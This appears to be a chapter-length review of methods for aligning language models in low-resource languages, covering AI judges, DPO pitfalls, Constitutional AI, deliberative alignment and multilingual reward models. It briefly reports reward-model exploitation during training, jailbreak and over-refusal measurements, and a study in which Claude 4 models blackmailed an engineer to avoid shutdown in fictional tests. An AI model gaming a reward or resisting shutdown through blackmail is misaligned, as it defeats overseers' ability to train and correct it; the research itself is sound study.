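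The method also depends on a reliable reward. Guo and colleagues found that when the reward came from a model instead of a program, longer training could teach the system to exploit the reward model's errors. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. For tasks without a reliable reward, they had people create supervised data. Most of what a general assistant does in Norwegian or isiZulu lacks a reliable reward.

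### Norwegian without Norwegian demonstrations

Samuel and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could supply the reward in Norwegian. They compared three models, all descended from the same base model, Mistral Nemo 12B:

| Model | Norwegian pretraining | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Yes | 1,000 English conversations, then reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian answers |
| Translated SFT | Yes | The same 1,000 conversations, then imitation of translated answers |
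| Mistral Nemo Instruct | No extra stage | The developer's own multilingual training, with no published details |

The first two models were trained on the same requests, from No Robots, a dataset of about 10,000 English requests with answers written by people. A strong translation model, Tower-Plus 72B, translated both the requests and the answers into Norwegian. The SFT model learned to reproduce the translated answers. The on-policy model was given only the translated requests and wrote eight answers to each. An AI judge scored these from 1 to 10 for correctness, style, safety, reasoning and suitable length. Its instructions did not include fluency as a criterion, but they capped the score for any English reply to a Norwegian request at 2.

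The judge was Mistral Nemo Instruct, the third model in the comparison. Samuel and colleagues chose it because it writes poor Norwegian, so the on-policy model could not have learned its fluency from the judge.

Five native speakers then compared the models' answers to 100 prompts for fluency alone. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won against the others, with ties counted as half a win.

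| Model | Against on-policy | Against translated SFT | Against Mistral Nemo Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | – | 67.5 | 91.8 |
| Translated SFT | 32.5 | – | 87.5 |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 8.2 | 12.5 | – |

The on-policy model clearly beat translated SFT. The speakers found the two equally fluent in about a third of comparisons, and in the rest the on-policy model won roughly 51 and lost 16. The SFT model's Norwegian was mostly good, with occasional traces of English. In one sample it wrote "på en natt i mai", a literal translation of "on one night in May", where Norwegian needs no preposition.

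The large lead over Mistral Nemo Instruct is weaker evidence about training methods. Both of the other models had extra pretraining on Norwegian text, which probably explains much of their advantage. A fairer test of multilingual fine-tuning would start from the same Norwegian base model.

### Which demonstrations the Norwegian model still used

The study needed no demonstrations in Norwegian, but it used English ones. Its first stage used the 1,000 conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected for LIMA. During reinforcement learning, the judge also received the human-written English answer to every request. The model in training never received these answers, but they affected its rewards. The judge had already been instruction-trained, and its prompt included ten sample evaluations with scores.

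The English answers may matter a great deal, because they let the judge check whether the Norwegian reply covers the same points as a correct answer, rather than rely on its own knowledge. Samuel and colleagues did not test a judge without reference answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work for requests that nobody has answered.

They tested how much the first stage affected the final model's fluency, using an automatic scorer that agreed with the native speakers' consensus 85.5% of the time. The final model scored 94.2% after one pass through the English conversations and 92.8% after four. After one pass through a Norwegian translation of the same conversations, it scored 91.0%, so even this brief exposure to translated answers slightly reduced fluency, and reinforcement learning did not reverse the loss. Translation quality also mattered. Models trained by SFT on the output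 of five translation systems scored between 68.2% and 85.7%, with Tower-Plus the best.

The judge's fluency made almost no difference to the fluency of the trained model. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight judges whose fluency scores ranged from 39.0% to 84.2%, and the resulting models all scored between 92.1% and 94.2%. But every judge scored between 86% and 92% on a Norwegian comprehension test, so the experiment does not cover judges that barely understand the language.

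Samuel and colleagues conclude that on-policy training preserves fluency but cannot suddenly create it. The Norwegian model had already learned to write well from billions of words of text, so reinforcement learning only had to preserve that ability. An isiZulu model would not start with the same advantage. The native speakers also ignored correctness and completeness when rating answers, and the study did not test safety, so the human ratings are evidence of natural wording, not of alignment as a whole.

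### How DPO can make both answers less likely

Many developers use DPO instead of reinforcement learning because it needs less computation, but it can make the preferred answer less likely. The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of the preferred answer has changed relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected answer to a tenth. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, although the model is now less likely to give either answer and more likely to give some other one.

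Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that preference training can make a model more likely to give an answer that means the opposite of the preferred one. They trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

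A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model represents each word by one number for how negative it is: 1 for "No", 1.2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". A word's score is this number multiplied by the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state by the difference between their numbers, 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. The score for "No" falls by 0.2 and the score for "Never" by 0.24, so "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended. But the score for "Yes" rises by 0.2. "No" and "Never" are so similar that subtracting one from the other removes most of what they have in common, and the remainder has the same sign as the number for "Yes".

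The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to pairs whose two answers had very similar internal representations. Removing these pairs prevented the fall more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

The single-word experiments gave similar results in base models that had not been through SFT, so skipping SFT does not avoid the problem. Skipping it may make the problem more common, because two bad answers from the same base model are likely to fail in similar ways. A developer who has only such pairs should at least check whether the preferred answers are becoming more probable during training.

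### Online and offline training in 23 languages

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with reinforcement learning in many languages at once. An earlier project, Okapi, had used preference training in 26 languages with heavily translated data, but models without any preference training later outperformed it. Dang and colleagues suspected that Okapi's data caused its weaker performance.

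One study translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages and collected two answers to each. One answer came from a model that responded directly in the target language. The other came from a weaker multilingual model that responded in English, and was then machine-translated. A reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. Preference training therefore treated most of the translated answers as examples to avoid, whereas SFT would have trained the model to imitate them.

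The researchers began with Aya 23 8B, which had already been through SFT in all 23 languages. They trained some copies offline, using DPO on the stored pairs, and others online with RLOO, in which the model writes two new answers to a prompt and each is rewarded according to how far its score exceeds the other's. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models with the original. The table shows win rate minus loss rate, in percentage points, averaged over the 23 languages.

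| Training data | DPO (offline) | RLOO (online) |
|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Five languages, 50,000 prompts | 4.7 | 18.6 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 9.9 | 16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 11.2 | 16.4 |

Online training with RLOO did better than DPO on every dataset. The difference was greatest with the five-language dataset, where RLOO won 54.4% of comparisons and DPO won 43.8%. RLOO also carried over better to the 18 languages missing from that dataset, where it led the original model by 19.4 points, compared with 3.8 for DPO. Preference data in English alone helped other languages a little, but adding data in a few more languages helped much more.

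The online model learned from its own answers and kept writing new ones during training, while DPO used a fixed set of answers by other models. Running DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs written by Aya itself would show how much of the benefit comes from each difference.

In online training with the larger set of 230,000 prompts, the RLOO model got markedly worse after half a pass through the data, and the table gives its best result before that. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model, which may be less reliable in some languages.

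### Learning from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that a pair of weak answers can improve a stronger model, as long as one is better than the other in a useful way. This contradicts the assumption in the argument so far that at least one answer in a pair has to be good.

Their simplest experiment used bold headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 of them per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that ranked an answer with three headings above one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the researchers reversed the preference, it wrote 1.1. DPO had moved the model in the direction of the difference between the paired answers, far beyond anything in the data, while SFT had moved it closer to the examples.

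The researchers then tested the idea on general ability. They started with Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, and generated answers with two smaller models from the Qwen 2.5 family. They always marked the larger Qwen model's answer as better, without checking whether it was. The table gives average scores on 11 tests.

| Training of the Tülu 3 model | Average score |
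|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.2 |
| DPO, 1.5B model's answers over 0.5B's | 59.3 |
| DPO, 3B model's answers over 1.5B's | 63.4 |
| DPO, original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The original pairs used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. The cheaper pairs, which were labeled by model size, did just as well. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels, so labeling by size was fairly accurate.

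Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simple classifier. They measured each model by its cosine similarity to a perfect one, where 1 means identical. Training helps when this quantity is positive:

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \text{noise}$$

The model in training has similarity $\alpha_0$, and the sources of the preferred and rejected answers have similarities $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$. If these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, the first term is 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.15. The model then improves if the noise is below 0.15, even though both sources are worse than the model. The noise is large when the sources' errors reinforce those the model already makes. This rarely happens in a classifier with many dimensions, because most errors are unrelated.

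The result weakens the case that preference training needs good answers, but it does not show that SFT is unnecessary. Tülu 3 had already been trained on many strong demonstrations, and a second model on which the method worked had also been through SFT. The quality of the preferred answer still mattered somewhat, since answers from the 1.5B model helped less than the size of the difference would suggest. Scores fell below the starting point when the preferred answers came from a 72B model and the rejected ones from a 32B or 14B model. In these pairs, even the rejected answers were better than the model's own. The probability of both answers dropped during this training, as in the experiments by Razin and colleagues.

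In a language such as isiZulu, the method would also need two models that actually differ in quality. If both write broken sentences, the larger one's answers may not be reliably better, and the pairs would be mostly noise.

### A few thousand translated pairs

Two papers from August 2026 try to get more use out of preference data. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) translated 3,000 English preference pairs into each of five languages. Their method, cross-lingual ranking, ranks four answers to the same question. For a Swahili question, the good Swahili answer comes first, then the good English one, the bad Swahili one and the bad English one. The loss compares every pair of answers, so the model learns both to answer well and to answer in Swahili. The loss also includes an ordinary SFT term that trains the model to reproduce the good Swahili answer.

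The researchers compared this with a standard combination of SFT and DPO on the same data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred each model to one trained with SFT alone.

| Language | Llama 3 8B, SFT and DPO | Llama 3 8B, ranking | Mistral 7B, SFT and DPO | Mistral 7B, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.4 | 62.4 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| Indonesian | 60.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 68.2 |
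| Korean | 66.0 | 68.8 | 52.9 | 63.7 |
| Swahili | 47.0 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 52.0 |
| Bengali | 36.9 | 55.7 | 24.6 | 48.6 |

In Swahili and Bengali, adding DPO made both models worse than SFT alone, so preference training was least reliable in the languages that most need a substitute for demonstrations. Ranking against English answers recovered most of the lost quality, but with Llama 2 7B the ranking method still lost to SFT in both languages, winning 43.7% of comparisons in Swahili and 36.8% in Bengali.

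The study cannot show whether SFT is unnecessary, because every method in it trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. Those answers are in effect 3,000 translated demonstrations per language, a tenth of which were set aside for testing. The same GPT-5 model translated the data and judged the results, so its style of Swahili may have influenced both.

### Five hundred labels for 50,000 pairs

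Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, addressed a shortage of labels instead. They found that activations differ slightly between preferred and rejected answers, even in a base model. They trained a simple classifier on the activations for 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and then ran ordinary preference training on the resulting data.

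The classifier was right only 57% to 62% of the time on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, but people agree with one another only about 63% of the time on that data. Asking the models directly to judge the same pairs worked worse. Five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 47% and 51%, which is no better than guessing.

Many inaccurate labels can be more useful than a few accurate ones. If 60% of 50,000 labels are right, the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones by 10,000. In practice the gain is much smaller, because a classifier repeats the same mistakes and they do not cancel out. With DPO, models trained on the classifier's labels beat those trained directly on the 500 original labels in four of five cases, though one of the four was almost a tie. Direct training usually did better once it had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 real labels, so in this test using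 the classifier saved between 500 and 2,000 labels.

The classifier may be most useful for groups whose preferences differ from those of typical annotators. In PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, the base model's activations separated preferred from rejected answers, but this separation shrank or disappeared in the aligned version. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that aligned models are poor judges for such groups. The classifier also reached 65% to 69% accuracy in seven languages other than English, including German, Chinese and Russian, but plenty of text exists in all seven.

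All the models in the main experiments had already undergone SFT on Alpaca, a set of English instructions with model-written answers. The method also assumes that 50,000 unlabeled pairs of answers already exist. A developer can generate these in an afternoon in English, but in isiZulu a model would first have to write the 100,000 answers, and the classifier would be of little use if nearly all of them were bad.

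## Constitutional AI: written principles in place of human labels

Galatolo and Beloucif reduced the number of human labels to 500. An earlier method from Anthropic used no human labels about harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote a list of short principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them, first to rewrite its own answers and then to choose between pairs of answers.

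A model needs thousands of labels to work out the rule behind them, because each label only marks which of two answers is better. A few written sentences can replace those labels because a large model has already read laws, advice columns and arguments about right and wrong during pretraining. An instruction to choose the less harmful answer points it to the relevant part of that knowledge. Bai and colleagues tested this on 438 pairs of answers and found that larger models identified the better answer more often, especially when they reasoned step by step first.

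### Rewriting an answer

The process starts with a model that developers have trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In an example from the paper, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app. The developer then asks the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model replies that using someone else's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next, the developer asks for a version without the harmful content, and the model advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.

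The developer keeps the original question and the rewritten answer as a demonstration that no person wrote, and discards the steps in between. Bai and colleagues repeated the process four times for each of 182,831 requests, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, which gave about 731,000 rewritten answers. They fine-tuned a base model on these and on ordinary helpful answers.

The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm from an answer. The critiques were often exaggerated or wrong, and large models did almost as well rewriting without them, while small models benefited more from them. Using more principles did not lower the answers' harmfulness scores, though the researchers expected it to make the answers more varied.

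### Comparing answers by a principle

The fine-tuned model next writes two answers to each question. Suppose answer A to the wifi question says only that hacking is wrong, while answer B explains the privacy problem and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. A second model, usually a base model, reads the question, both answers and a principle. One of the principles asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities that this model gives to the two options become the label:

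$$p_B = \frac{P(\mathrm{B})}{P(\mathrm{A}) + P(\mathrm{B})}$$

If it gives B a probability of 0.56 and A a probability of 0.14, then $p_B$ is 0.8. The reward model learns to match this figure instead of treating B as the certain winner. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it does so exactly when B's score exceeds A's by

$$r_B - r_A = \log\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}$$

The right score gap for a label of 0.8 is 1.4, but no gap is large enough for a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with graded labels than with labels of only 0 or 1. When the second model reasoned step by step before choosing, almost every label it produced was close to 0 or 1, so they limited its labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. This kept the ideal gap to about 0.4 or less. Without the limit, the final models gave more extreme answers.

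Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it does with human labels. In the wifi example, it makes answers like B more likely.

### Human data and results in 2022

The method still used a great deal of human work. Crowd workers had written 42,496 of the requests while trying to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and a model wrote the other 140,335 by following examples. People also supplied 135,296 comparisons of answers for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on these and 182,831 comparisons by the AI model. A developer with no helpfulness data in isiZulu would therefore still lack much of what the method needs.

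Crowd workers found the final model less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm, with little loss of helpfulness. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the older human labels had rewarded evasive refusals, while the workers comparing the models were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. But this also shows an advantage of written principles, since a developer can change them without collecting the labels again.

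Too much training made the model harsh towards users or led it to add stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to harmful requests. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### Teaching the policy itself

A model trained with Constitutional AI learns from rewritten answers and scores, but its training data does not include the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of a safety policy. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

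OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. For each safety-related request, it then places the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, then an answer. For the wifi question, the model might write that the policy forbids help with unauthorised access but allows advice on securing one's own network. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor examples.

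OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts but keeps the reasoning and answers. Fine-tuning on this data teaches the model to recall the relevant rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model follows. People have to write the policy but not the reasoning or answers.

In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it refused fewer harmless requests. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the policy text.

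OpenAI reports strong generalisation to unfamiliar situations but gives no results by language. Its closest example is a request in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The model decodes the text, recognises a request for payments that the police cannot trace, and refuses. A request translated into isiZulu poses a similar problem, but understanding it takes knowledge of the language rather than just a mechanical decoding rule.

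A related technique had already worked in several languages. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) describes how the *Aya Model*'s developers trained it to behave as if a written safety instruction were always in its prompt. Human experts found that this reduced harmful answers to adversarial requests by 78% to 89%.

### An open version in five languages

OpenAI did not publish its policies or training data in a reusable form. *STAR-1* (2025) therefore set out policies for eight categories of harm, based partly on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and had DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning. The dataset contains about 1,000 examples. In an experiment published by BlueDot Impact, Zahraa Al Sahili translated it for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on two tests, averaged over English,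 Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| English questions and reasoning | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Translated questions, English reasoning | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Translated questions and reasoning | 82.6 | 84.2 |

Translating the questions brought most of the gain. Translating the reasoning as well added only one or two points, though Al Sahili emphasises the value of this step. An AI judge scored the answers, the experiment did not measure over-refusal, and all five languages have far more text than isiZulu.

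In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three small open models on refusals from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, but not on the reasoning behind them. The models became less safe. The missing reasoning is one possible cause, although the experiment did not isolate it.

### Training on reasons

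Anthropic replaced its short list of principles with a much longer text, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), whose licence lets anyone use it for any purpose. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the new text relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, but keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training data and to rank answers.

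In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested how much the reasons matter. Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. On three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt and removed those instructions before training, much as OpenAI had done with its policy. The new answers discussed ethics and values more often, and the rate fell to about 3%.

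In another dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. Claude wrote the question and a first answer, then rewrote the answer using the relevant section of the constitution. This rewrite closely resembles the one in Constitutional AI. Training on the rewritten answers reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% when the researchers skipped the rewrite. The dataset had only 3 million tokens, while the researchers needed about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests to get a similar result.

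Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on machine-written documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The model learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material written as conversations, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that teaching principles and showing demonstrations works better than doing either alone.

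Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the company's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have not used blackmail in this test. It adds that the company's checks cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions in other situations. The tests were not designed to compare languages. Claude could write the training data because it already understood the constitution and the dilemmas.

### What the model must already understand

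Written principles can turn knowledge that a model already has into behaviour. They are therefore more likely to help in Swahili, where Ifebi and colleagues' models seemed to detect harm but did not refuse, than in isiZulu or Yoruba. A model that fails to detect harm would write critiques of requests it had misunderstood, and its comparisons would be mostly noise.

Graded labels limit this damage only if the labeling model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty. If it cannot interpret either answer, it should assign each a probability of 0.5, which trains the reward model to score the two equally. If it instead assigns a high probability to a guess, the reward model learns its mistakes.

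Rewriting an answer takes more skill than comparing two. Samuel and colleagues' model stayed fluent even though its judge wrote poor Norwegian. If that judge had rewritten the answers for SFT, its language errors would have entered the training data. If a judge understands a language but writes it badly, a developer could therefore skip the rewriting and use only the comparisons, provided the model being trained can write good answers.

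Principles are similarly limited in specialist fields. Instructing a model to give the answer a careful doctor would give helps little if the model lacks the doctor's knowledge, although experts can write more specific criteria.

### Global and local harms

A model can parse every word of a request and still fail to detect the harm because it lacks local knowledge, as in the example of the black magic accusation in Java. A general principle against harm does not supply that knowledge.

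Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write requests that might draw out harmful answers and to label each harm as global or local. People everywhere recognise a global harm, such as encouraging suicide, while recognising a local one takes knowledge of a particular culture or history. One Filipino example is a request for reasons why the Badjao should not receive an education. The Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out, so listing reasons would support real discrimination.

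The native speakers wrote 7,419 requests. About a third concerned local harms, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. This was too little data for training, so the researchers took 100 requests per language, half of them local, and had Command R+, a multilingual model, write variations. Command R+ and a version of Aya 23 then answered the requests, and GPT-4 chose the better answers.

The researchers used this data to train Aya 23 8B in six languages, with safety examples making up 15% of the mixture. The table shows the percentage of answers GPT-4 rated harmful, by which harms the safety examples covered. Before training, the rates were about 26% for local harms and 36% for global ones.

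| Test requests and method | Global only | Local only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, SFT | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Local, SFT then DPO | 10.7 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Global, SFT | 12.7 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Global, SFT then DPO | 12.2 | 8.0 | 12.9 |

Training on global harms also worked well against local ones. More surprisingly, DPO on local harms alone gave the lowest rates of both. With SFT, the differences were small. The study did not compare the native speakers' requests with translated English ones, so it does not show how much their work improved the training. In one exception to the average improvement, local harms became more common in French, even though harmful answers as a whole fell by 32%.

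GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and also graded the results, so it could miss the same local harms both times. When native speakers checked a sample, they rated 30.5% of the DPO model's answers as harmful, while GPT-4 rated 14.4% as harmful. For the original model, the figures were 56.7% and 30.8%. Training roughly halved the rate by either measure, but the native speakers' rate was still about twice GPT-4's.

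### Writing down local knowledge

Bai and colleagues chose their principles informally, and they recommended that a wider group revise and adapt them to the places where a model would be used. For a model used in Java, for example, someone could add a rule against helping to accuse a neighbour of black magic. Writing such a rule would take far less time than labelling thousands of answers, but the writer has to know that the danger exists.

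*How I Aligned Your Model* tried to automate this step for up to 60 languages. A model wrote a "cultural card" for each language, describing local groups, organisations, institutions and events. The researchers replaced the dangerous words in harmful English requests with labelled gaps, so that a model could translate the rest without refusing. The model then filled the gaps with general terms or, where they fitted, with names from the card. Filling the same gaps with harmless words produced requests for measuring over-refusal.

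Most of the leading models tested gave unsafe responses less often to the local versions than to the translated ones. Even so, when a model failed on only one of the two versions, it was the local one about 45% of the time.

The researchers also trained models on requests made this way, using SFT followed by DPO on the model's own answers. The unsafe rate of Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, fell from 10.3% to 1.4%, and its over-refusal rate fell from 10.3% to 6.3%, but its school maths score also fell, from 63.3% to 51.4%. For Olmo-3-7B, the unsafe rate fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Safety improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data.

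Safety experts who spoke 11 of the languages rated the requests' cultural fit at 4.46 out of 5 on average. They agreed with 91% of the labels for harmful requests but only 65% of those for harmless ones, often because a supposedly harmless version still seemed harmful to them. They judged only the requests they were shown, so their ratings can't show which local dangers the cards left out. Gemma 4 wrote the cards and Gemini checked them, while people reviewed them by hand only in the few languages used to develop the method. The cards would probably omit any danger that neither model has information about.

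## Bodo: AI judges in a language they barely know

The quality of AI feedback depends on how well the judge knows the language, and the judge may know it no better than the model being trained. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested reward models in Bodo, a language spoken mainly in the Indian state of Assam. In one example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1-8B scored a safe and an unsafe answer to a request for help with hotwiring cars, in English, Hindi and Bodo. The safe answer scored higher in English and Hindi. In Bodo, the unsafe answer scored −2.45 and the safe one −3.64, so training on these scores would have rewarded a model for helping with the request.

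One request proves little, but over 700 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the same reward model chose the better answer in Bodo 54% of the time, and a smaller one built on Llama 3.2-3B did so 53% of the time. Their scores in Bodo were therefore nearly uninformative rather than reversed. The clearest reversal was in Santali, another Indian language, where the larger model chose the better answer in only 43.8% of pairs, a figure that chance alone would rarely produce with 700 pairs. Yet the same model scored 61% in Santali on HH-RLHF, the dataset of human preferences, so whether it tended to choose the better or the worse answer depended on the content as well as the language.

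### Choosing examples for the judge's prompt

Ghosal and colleagues left the reward models unchanged and added up to eight examples to the prompt, each a question with an answer labelled good or bad. Most of the benefit depends on which examples the reward model is given, so they trained a retriever, a small model that picks examples from a large collection. Their retriever, called RELIC, learns which examples help the reward model separate good answers from bad ones, whereas an ordinary retriever picks examples that resemble the question.

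The collection covers nine Indian languages with more text, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. The method draws on those whose text is most similar to the target language, as measured by a multilingual model. These languages need not share an origin with the target. Bodo and Manipuri are Sino-Tibetan and Santali is Austroasiatic, while the nine others are all Indo-Aryan or Dravidian.

To train the retriever for Bodo, the researchers start with a Bodo answer already labelled good or bad. The retriever finds the 25 most similar good examples and the 25 most similar bad ones in, say, Hindi, which can be combined into 625 pairs. The reward model scores the Bodo answer once with each pair in its prompt. If the answer is good, the most useful pair is the one that gives it the highest score, and if it is bad, the one that gives it the lowest. Training then teaches the retriever to rank that pair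 first by minimising this loss:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\phi(a)\cdot\psi(\tilde{e})}}{\sum_{e} e^{\phi(a)\cdot\psi(e)}}$$

Here $a$ is the Bodo question and answer, $\tilde{e}$ is the most useful pair, and the sum runs over all 625 pairs. The functions $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn texts into vectors, and a larger product of two vectors means a higher rank.

The table shows how often the larger reward model chose the better answer on PKU-SafeRLHF, as percentages.

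| Examples in the prompt | Bodo | Santali | Manipuri | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 62.5 |
| Chosen at random | 55.4 | 45.9 | 45.4 | 56.5 |
| Chosen by shared words | 48.2 | 43.9 | 48.3 | 66.9 |
| Chosen by similar vectors | 57.5 | 45.8 | 50.9 | 68.3 |
| Retriever trained for relevance | 58.7 | 46.7 | 54.2 | 71.7 |
| RELIC | 64.3 | 67.9 | 62.8 | 77.7 |

RELIC also did best on HH-RLHF and on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to factual questions, with accuracies between 58% and 68%. Part of its lead comes from its larger collection of examples. The retriever trained for relevance had examples only in the target language and averaged 57.8% over the four languages. Adding examples in the nine other languages raised this to 64.1%, and RELIC's training objective raised it to 68.1%.

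The method still needs labels in the target language. Ghosal and colleagues used 1,000 labelled answers in each language, though each answer needs only a good-or-bad label, not a second answer for comparison. They made the data by translating English datasets and checking the results by hand, so the experiments do not show how RELIC would handle questions that Bodo speakers write themselves. They also did not train a language model with the improved scores.

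### Borrowing a reward model from another language

Results from an earlier study are much more encouraging. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human judgments in one language and used it to align a language model in another. They tested this on summarising in six languages (English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese) and on open conversation in English, Spanish and Russian. Some experiments used reinforcement learning and others used best-of-n, in which the model writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest score.

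The borrowed reward models generally helped. In the best cases, people preferred the aligned model's answer to the unaligned model's more than 70% of the time. With best-of-n, the borrowed models averaged a 58.8% win rate on summarisation, compared with 57.5% for reward models trained on preference data machine-translated into the target language. English was most often the best language to borrow from.

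A reward model trained in another language sometimes beat one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up accidental biases from its training data, such as giving higher scores to particular words. A Spanish model can exploit these biases in a Spanish reward model, but it rarely writes the words that a German reward model scores too highly. To test this, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation when the reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another, a small difference in the direction they expected.

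These results do not contradict the Bodo results. A borrowed reward model has to understand the new language, and the six languages that Wu and colleagues used all have plenty of text. They warn that the pattern may differ where text is scarcer. Ghosal and colleagues' reward model also worked in Hindi, at least on the hotwiring request. The limit is therefore probably the amount of text in the language that the judge was pretrained on, not the lack of human judgments in that language.

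Wu and colleagues also tried replacing demonstrations in the target language with ones translated from another language. The fine-tuned model became much worse, though much of the loss came from a mismatch in style, since the translated summaries came from different kinds of document. Reinforcement learning with a borrowed reward model usually made up most of the difference, but best-of-n did not, because it can only choose among answers the fine-tuned model already writes.

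### Tests of judges in 23 languages

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested 25 judges on about 2,900 pairs of answers per language, most of them translated from RewardBench, an English test. The judges were reward models, language models prompted to compare answers, and models trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as scores. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of these judges in languages other than English.

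| Judge | Kind | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted | 83.5 | 81.9 (Persian) | 85.2 (French) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompted | 76.6 | 74.3 (Korean) | 77.8 (Dutch, Portuguese) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 76.2 | 64.0 (Hebrew) | 79.8 (Spanish) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Reward model | 70.5 | 60.5 (Greek) | 75.5 (Portuguese) |
| Tülu 2 13B | DPO | 68.1 | 57.5 (Persian) | 73.6 (German) |

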